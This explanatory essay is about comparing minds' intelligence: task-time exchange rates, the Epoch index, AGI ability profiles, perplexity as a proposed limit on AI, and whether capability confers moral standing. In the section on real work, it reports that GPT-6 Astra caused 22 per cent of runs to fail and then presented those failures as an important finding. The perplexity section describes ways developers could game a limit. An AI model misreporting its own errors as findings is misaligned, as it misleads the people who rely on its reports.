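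Dividing each person's times by the other's removes the units, but the comparison then depends on whose times are the divisor. Measured against Agnes, Bruno takes 2, 0.25 and 2 times as long, an average of 1.42. Measured against Bruno, Agnes takes 0.5, 4 and 0.5 times as long, an average of 1.67, so each looks slower than the other. The geometric mean avoids this, but it still needs weights. If the negotiation has weight w and the other two tasks share the rest, the weighted average of log₂(T_A / T_B) is 3w − 1. Bruno is ahead if the negotiation counts for more than a third of the total, and Agnes if it counts for less.

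If one mind is ahead on every task, as Clara would be if she needed 1, 4 and 3 hours, it ranks first without any rule for combining results across tasks.

How often one mind beats another on every test depends on how strongly abilities correlate. If scores on ten tests follow bell curves and each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.33, which is typical for people, one of two randomly chosen people will be ahead on all ten about 9 per cent of the time. If the correlation is 0.9, close to the figure for exam subjects among AI models, this rises to about 61 per cent.

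### The case for one scale

A common scale makes it possible to compare minds that have never done the same tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, is built for this. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, a method from human testing that places test-takers and tests on the same scale. In a simple version,

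expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Suppose that a is 0.1 and D is 150. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50 per cent, and one with a capability of 170 should score 88 per cent. Another model may have taken only a much harder benchmark, but if enough models have taken both, they link the two and the comparison still works. Developers can also add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones.

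A single resource-based measure is useful for comparing very different minds. But its formula, like METR's for time horizons, has no term for specialised abilities, so their effects appear as errors in its predictions.

The second attraction of a single scale is that it might give "twice as intelligent" a meaning. The index can't do this, because adding 100 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. A score of 160 therefore doesn't represent twice as much intelligence as a score of 80. A constant exchange rate would do better, because a mind that was twice as intelligent would then do any task in half the time. Agnes is twice as good as Bruno at proofs and routes in this sense, but we can't say that she is twice as intelligent overall.

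### Kelly's argument and the replies

The writer Kevin Kelly argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence has no single dimension, and so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He thinks intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, which different creatures have in different amounts. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid thousands of acorns. Kelly criticises people who draw intelligence as a line running from a small animal to a genius, "as if intelligence were a sound level in decibels". Such a picture makes it easy to imagine extending the line far beyond people.

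A commentary in The New Atlantis supports his view and calls treating intelligence as one bounded thing "false reification". Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* finds his argument unconvincing.

Kelly is probably right that intelligence has many dimensions, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Clara is faster than Agnes and Bruno on all three tasks, so it makes sense to call her better at them, even if proofs and negotiation have nothing in common. An AI system could be smarter than people in the same way. It wouldn't have to be better at everything, since few people would care if it was worse at remembering acorns but better at everything else.

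The comparison with the squirrel also depends on which resources count. A person with a map and a notebook can record thousands of hiding places. If external memory is allowed, the squirrel's advantage may disappear, and there are fewer tasks on which neither mind is clearly ahead.

Some people who doubt superintelligence still rely on a single scale of intelligence. The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch* recommends Kelly's essay alongside one by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang. Chiang argues that people with IQs of 160 have never managed to raise someone else's IQ from 70 to 100, which should be easier than creating an intelligence greater than their own. He assumes that the first task is easier because the numbers are lower, which depends on the kind of scale that Kelly rejects.

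*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) makes a more careful case against a single number. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, and argues that any way of reducing this to one quantity is arbitrary. It predicts that AI systems will be "strange", with superhuman insight on some problems and errors that few people would make on others, sometimes within the same subject. That fits the case of Agnes and Bruno well. However, a weighting that is arbitrary for minds in general need not be arbitrary for a particular purpose. For example, a haulage company that plans 50 routes for every negotiation has good reason to hire Agnes.

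### Profiles of separate abilities

A profile gives several scores instead of one. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total, based on the hierarchy of human abilities that grew partly out of John B. Carroll's work. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent, both with very uneven profiles. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing long-term memories.

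The total depends on letting strength in one ability compensate for weakness in another. If Hendrycks and colleagues had used the geometric mean, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would have made its total zero. In a comment on *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a reader mentions a scoring method that penalises uneven profiles less drastically than the geometric mean but still cuts GPT-5's score from 57 to about 24 per cent.

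Neither an equally weighted average of abilities nor their geometric mean seems right for people. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, but his IQ remained above average. An equally weighted average would treat his amnesia as a minor weakness, while the geometric mean would score his intelligence as zero.

Social skill has little influence on the total. None of the ten abilities is specifically social, and theory of mind counts only as part of reasoning. A system could therefore be very bad at Bruno's speciality and still score more than 90 per cent.

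In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues first rate the demands of each question on 18 scales, one of which covers modelling other minds and social cognition. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

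This makes it possible to predict how a model will do on a new task from what the task requires. Suppose that preparing for a negotiation requires level 2 in knowledge and level 4 in social cognition. A model at level 5 in knowledge and 2 in social cognition will probably fail, even though its average ability (3.5) is higher than the average requirement (3). A model at level 3 in knowledge and 4 in social cognition has the same average ability but a much better chance of succeeding. The profile can also explain the first model's failure, which an overall score can't.

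But each score in a profile is itself a summary. If social skill has separate components, Bruno's level for social cognition depends on how many questions the test has about each one. Splitting the scale would help, but the same problem could recur within each part.

Two models can also have the same score even if they succeed at different levels of difficulty. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, recommend looking at how success changes as tasks get harder, meaning that they need more resources. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, a model that solves only the easy ones gets the same average as one that solves half of the easy ones and half of the hard ones. The first model is much more useful to someone who needs to know when to trust it.

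They measure this with the spread S of a model's successes across levels of difficulty:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, and generality = 1/S,

where ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the model solves. Used alone, this formula can give perverse results. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 5 has a generality of about 0.31. One that solves everything up to difficulty 10 has a generality of only 0.11, because its successes are more spread out, even though it can do everything the first model can and more. The measure therefore makes sense only for comparing models of similar overall ability.

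### Level on the index, far apart at work

Epoch's results show that a single score can obscure differences between models in specific abilities. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score on the index and set a record of 170 on its mathematics-only version. Claude Fable 5.1 was slightly behind overall but ahead on software engineering.

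Epoch also tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. The October figures come from Hong and colleagues and the November ones from Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

| Test | OpenAI's model | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|
| Index, all benchmarks | GPT-6 Astra: 166 | Claude Fable 5.1: 164 |
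| Index, software engineering only | GPT-6 Astra: 164 | Claude Fable 5.1: 167 |
| Epoch's own work, October | GPT-6 Astra: 65% | Claude Fable 5.1: 65% |
| Epoch's own work, November | GPT-6.2 Astra: 65% | Claude Fable 5.2: 82% |

The two models in the last row scored about the same on the index but differed by 17 points on Epoch's work, so the index would have been little help to someone choosing an assistant for this kind of research.

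The percentages from Epoch's work can mislead too. They give the share of an employee's requirements that the model met, and none of the six models in the November test met the full standard on any task. The requirements a model misses may also be the hardest. In one October experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs it was studying produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who did that would have to redo the work, whatever else they got right.

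Epoch had also dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. That makes sense for a test of what AI still can't do, but the average therefore understates how much of the original work AI can handle.

A different choice of tasks favours the other model. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and cybersecurity, and deliberately left out other fields, such as government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it was weak at software engineering.

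A score can also leave out how much of a resource the model used. Claude Fable 5.2 led another index, run by Artificial Analysis, with a score of 65. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the model took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, and generated almost four times as much text as the typical model. That may be worthwhile for checking software overnight, but a model that slow can't help someone who has two seconds to answer a colleague's remark. The measurement claim requires a score for a stated amount of resource, and this score was for whatever amount the model happened to use.

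### Perplexity as a limit on AI

A single number could matter far more if governments or companies used it to decide which AI systems developers may build. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week earlier, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text.

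A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = average of −ln p over all the tokens.

Suppose a model gives the next four tokens probabilities of ½, ½, ¼ and 1. Its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, which means it was as uncertain on average as someone choosing between two equally likely options each time. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity is the geometric mean of 1/p, where p is the probability given to each token, so it already includes a rule for combining results across tokens.

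Pachocki measures this on the base model, the model after pretraining on large amounts of text but before any later training. He argues that surprising new abilities mainly emerge as models get better at prediction. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit to not crossing common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

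The best practical argument for a general measure is that it might give warning of abilities nobody had thought to test. Separate limits on hacking, persuasion and biology would not cover those untested abilities.

The data do suggest that perplexity tracks something important. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the figures OpenAI published for 13 models. Pretraining loss, another name for log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI calculated these figures on text from its own codebase, so they mainly measure how well a model predicts OpenAI's code and provide little direct evidence about skills like Bruno's.

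Perplexity also doesn't measure much of what makes models capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexities despite being released almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and from models that reason before answering. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. In the persuasion experiments, too, post-training often mattered more than a model's size.

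A cap on perplexity would therefore slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's index rose 52 per cent as fast as the scores of the best open models (uncertainty range 35 to 75 per cent). If this holds for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. But Ivanov is unsure whether it does, and companies might put more effort into later training if a cap left them no alternative.

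Comparing different companies' models is difficult because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with the values of −ln p adding up to 84 for both. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their log-perplexities are 0.84 and 0.56, so only the second falls below a limit of 0.7. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, provided both models were tested on the same text.

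Developers could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because the model gives that letter a probability of zero. An auditor would spot this trick easily, but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly if somebody lifted or broke the limit. They still support the proposal, since it would give people more time and later agreements could fill the gaps.

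Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but argues that a limit on loss is easy to game and ignores much of what makes models capable. It would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards, which has its own alignment problems.

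Kaplan's objections would apply in some form to almost any single measure. Suppose a regulator bans any system that can do the proof, the negotiation and the route plan in a total of less than 15 hours. A system that needs one minute each for the proof and the route plan but 20 hours for the negotiation would be legal, even though it does proofs 120 times as fast as Agnes. Its developer would have a strong incentive to leave it bad at negotiating.

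However, a limit doesn't have to rank all minds correctly to be useful, as long as dangerous systems rarely stay below it. An imperfect measure could therefore be worth having alongside tests of particular abilities. But perplexity is a strange choice for limiting how far AI may exceed *people*. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next token than even quite small language models. By this measure, AI overtook people years ago, when it was still far behind them at most other things.

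### Would a scale of intelligence rank minds morally?

People sometimes assume that a more intelligent being matters more. This would have the strange consequence that Agnes's headache is worse than an equally painful one of Bruno's if we ranked them by tasks won, but less bad if we ranked them by total hours.

In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that moral standing comes in degrees. In his view, animals count morally, but people count for more because they have more developed capacities for things like complex thought, planning and self-awareness. To use invented numbers, if a person has a standing of 1 and a mouse has a standing of 0.1, a pain of 5 units counts as 5 when the person feels it and 0.5 when the mouse does. The main alternative is that equal suffering counts equally, whoever feels it.

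Kagan suggests that moral standing may come in only a few levels, with ordinary differences between people too small to matter, so it wouldn't be proportional to a test score. Agnes and Bruno would be on the same level, but beings with far greater capacities than ours might be on a higher one. Another difficulty concerns people with severe cognitive disabilities. Kagan suggests that someone who could have had the usual human capacities gets some extra standing for that reason, which many critics find unsatisfying.

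A measure of ability can establish only that one mind performs better than another. Getting from there to moral standing takes a further premise, and there are two main candidates:

1. The interests of a more capable mind count for more, even when the interests are equally strong.
2. A more capable mind can feel more, and stronger feelings matter more.

The first is a moral claim, which no test of skill at proofs or negotiation could confirm. An employer can give Bruno the negotiating job because he is better at it, without supposing that his pain matters more.

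The second claim is partly factual, and the facts are unclear. Intelligence can add to suffering, as when someone dreads an operation for weeks. It can also reduce suffering, because a person at the dentist knows the pain will soon be over, while a dog at the vet does not. If feeling matters and intelligence does not, an AI system that felt nothing would have no welfare to protect, even if it outperformed people at everything.

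Some people have proposed neuron counts as a rough guide to how much an animal matters. Adam Shriver criticises this in *Why Neuron Counts Shouldn't Be Used as Proxies for Moral Weight* (2022), written for the research group Rethink Priorities. One argument for the proposal is that more neurons mean more intelligence, and more intelligence means more moral weight. Shriver questions both steps. Another is that more neurons produce more intense experiences, but he finds little support for this in neuroscience. A third is that some morally important abilities require a minimum number of neurons. That may be true, but then the count would matter only near that minimum. He concludes that neuron counts should not be used alone, though they may be useful alongside other evidence.

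Comparing minds by neuron count gives different results depending on which neurons are counted. If how much a mind matters were proportional to its total number of neurons, an African elephant, with about 257 billion, would matter three times as much as a person, with about 86 billion. But nearly all of the elephant's neurons are in its cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. If only neurons in the cerebral cortex counted, people would matter nearly three times as much as elephants, because they have about 16 billion there and elephants have about 5.6 billion.

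Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton argue in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (2020) that even consciousness can't be put on a single scale. They distinguish five dimensions:

- how rich an animal's perceptions are
- how rich its positive and negative feelings are
- how unified its experience is at any one moment
- how far its experience connects the past, present and future
- how aware it is of itself as distinct from the world

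Perception may need dividing further, since an animal can have rich experiences of smell and poor ones of colour. An octopus might have vivid perceptions but a less unified experience than a mammal, because so much of its nervous system is in its arms. Scrub jays remember what food they hid, where and how long ago, so they might do well on the dimension for time. These profiles are hypotheses to guide experiments, and researchers can't yet measure most of them directly.

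The five dimensions also differ in how they bear on moral standing. If moral standing depends on how good or bad a life feels, the second dimension is the most important, and excellent memory or eyesight may add little. If it depends on having plans that death would interrupt, the fourth matters much more. An animal could therefore rank above another on one moral view and below it on the other, even if people holding the two views agreed about everything in both animals' minds.
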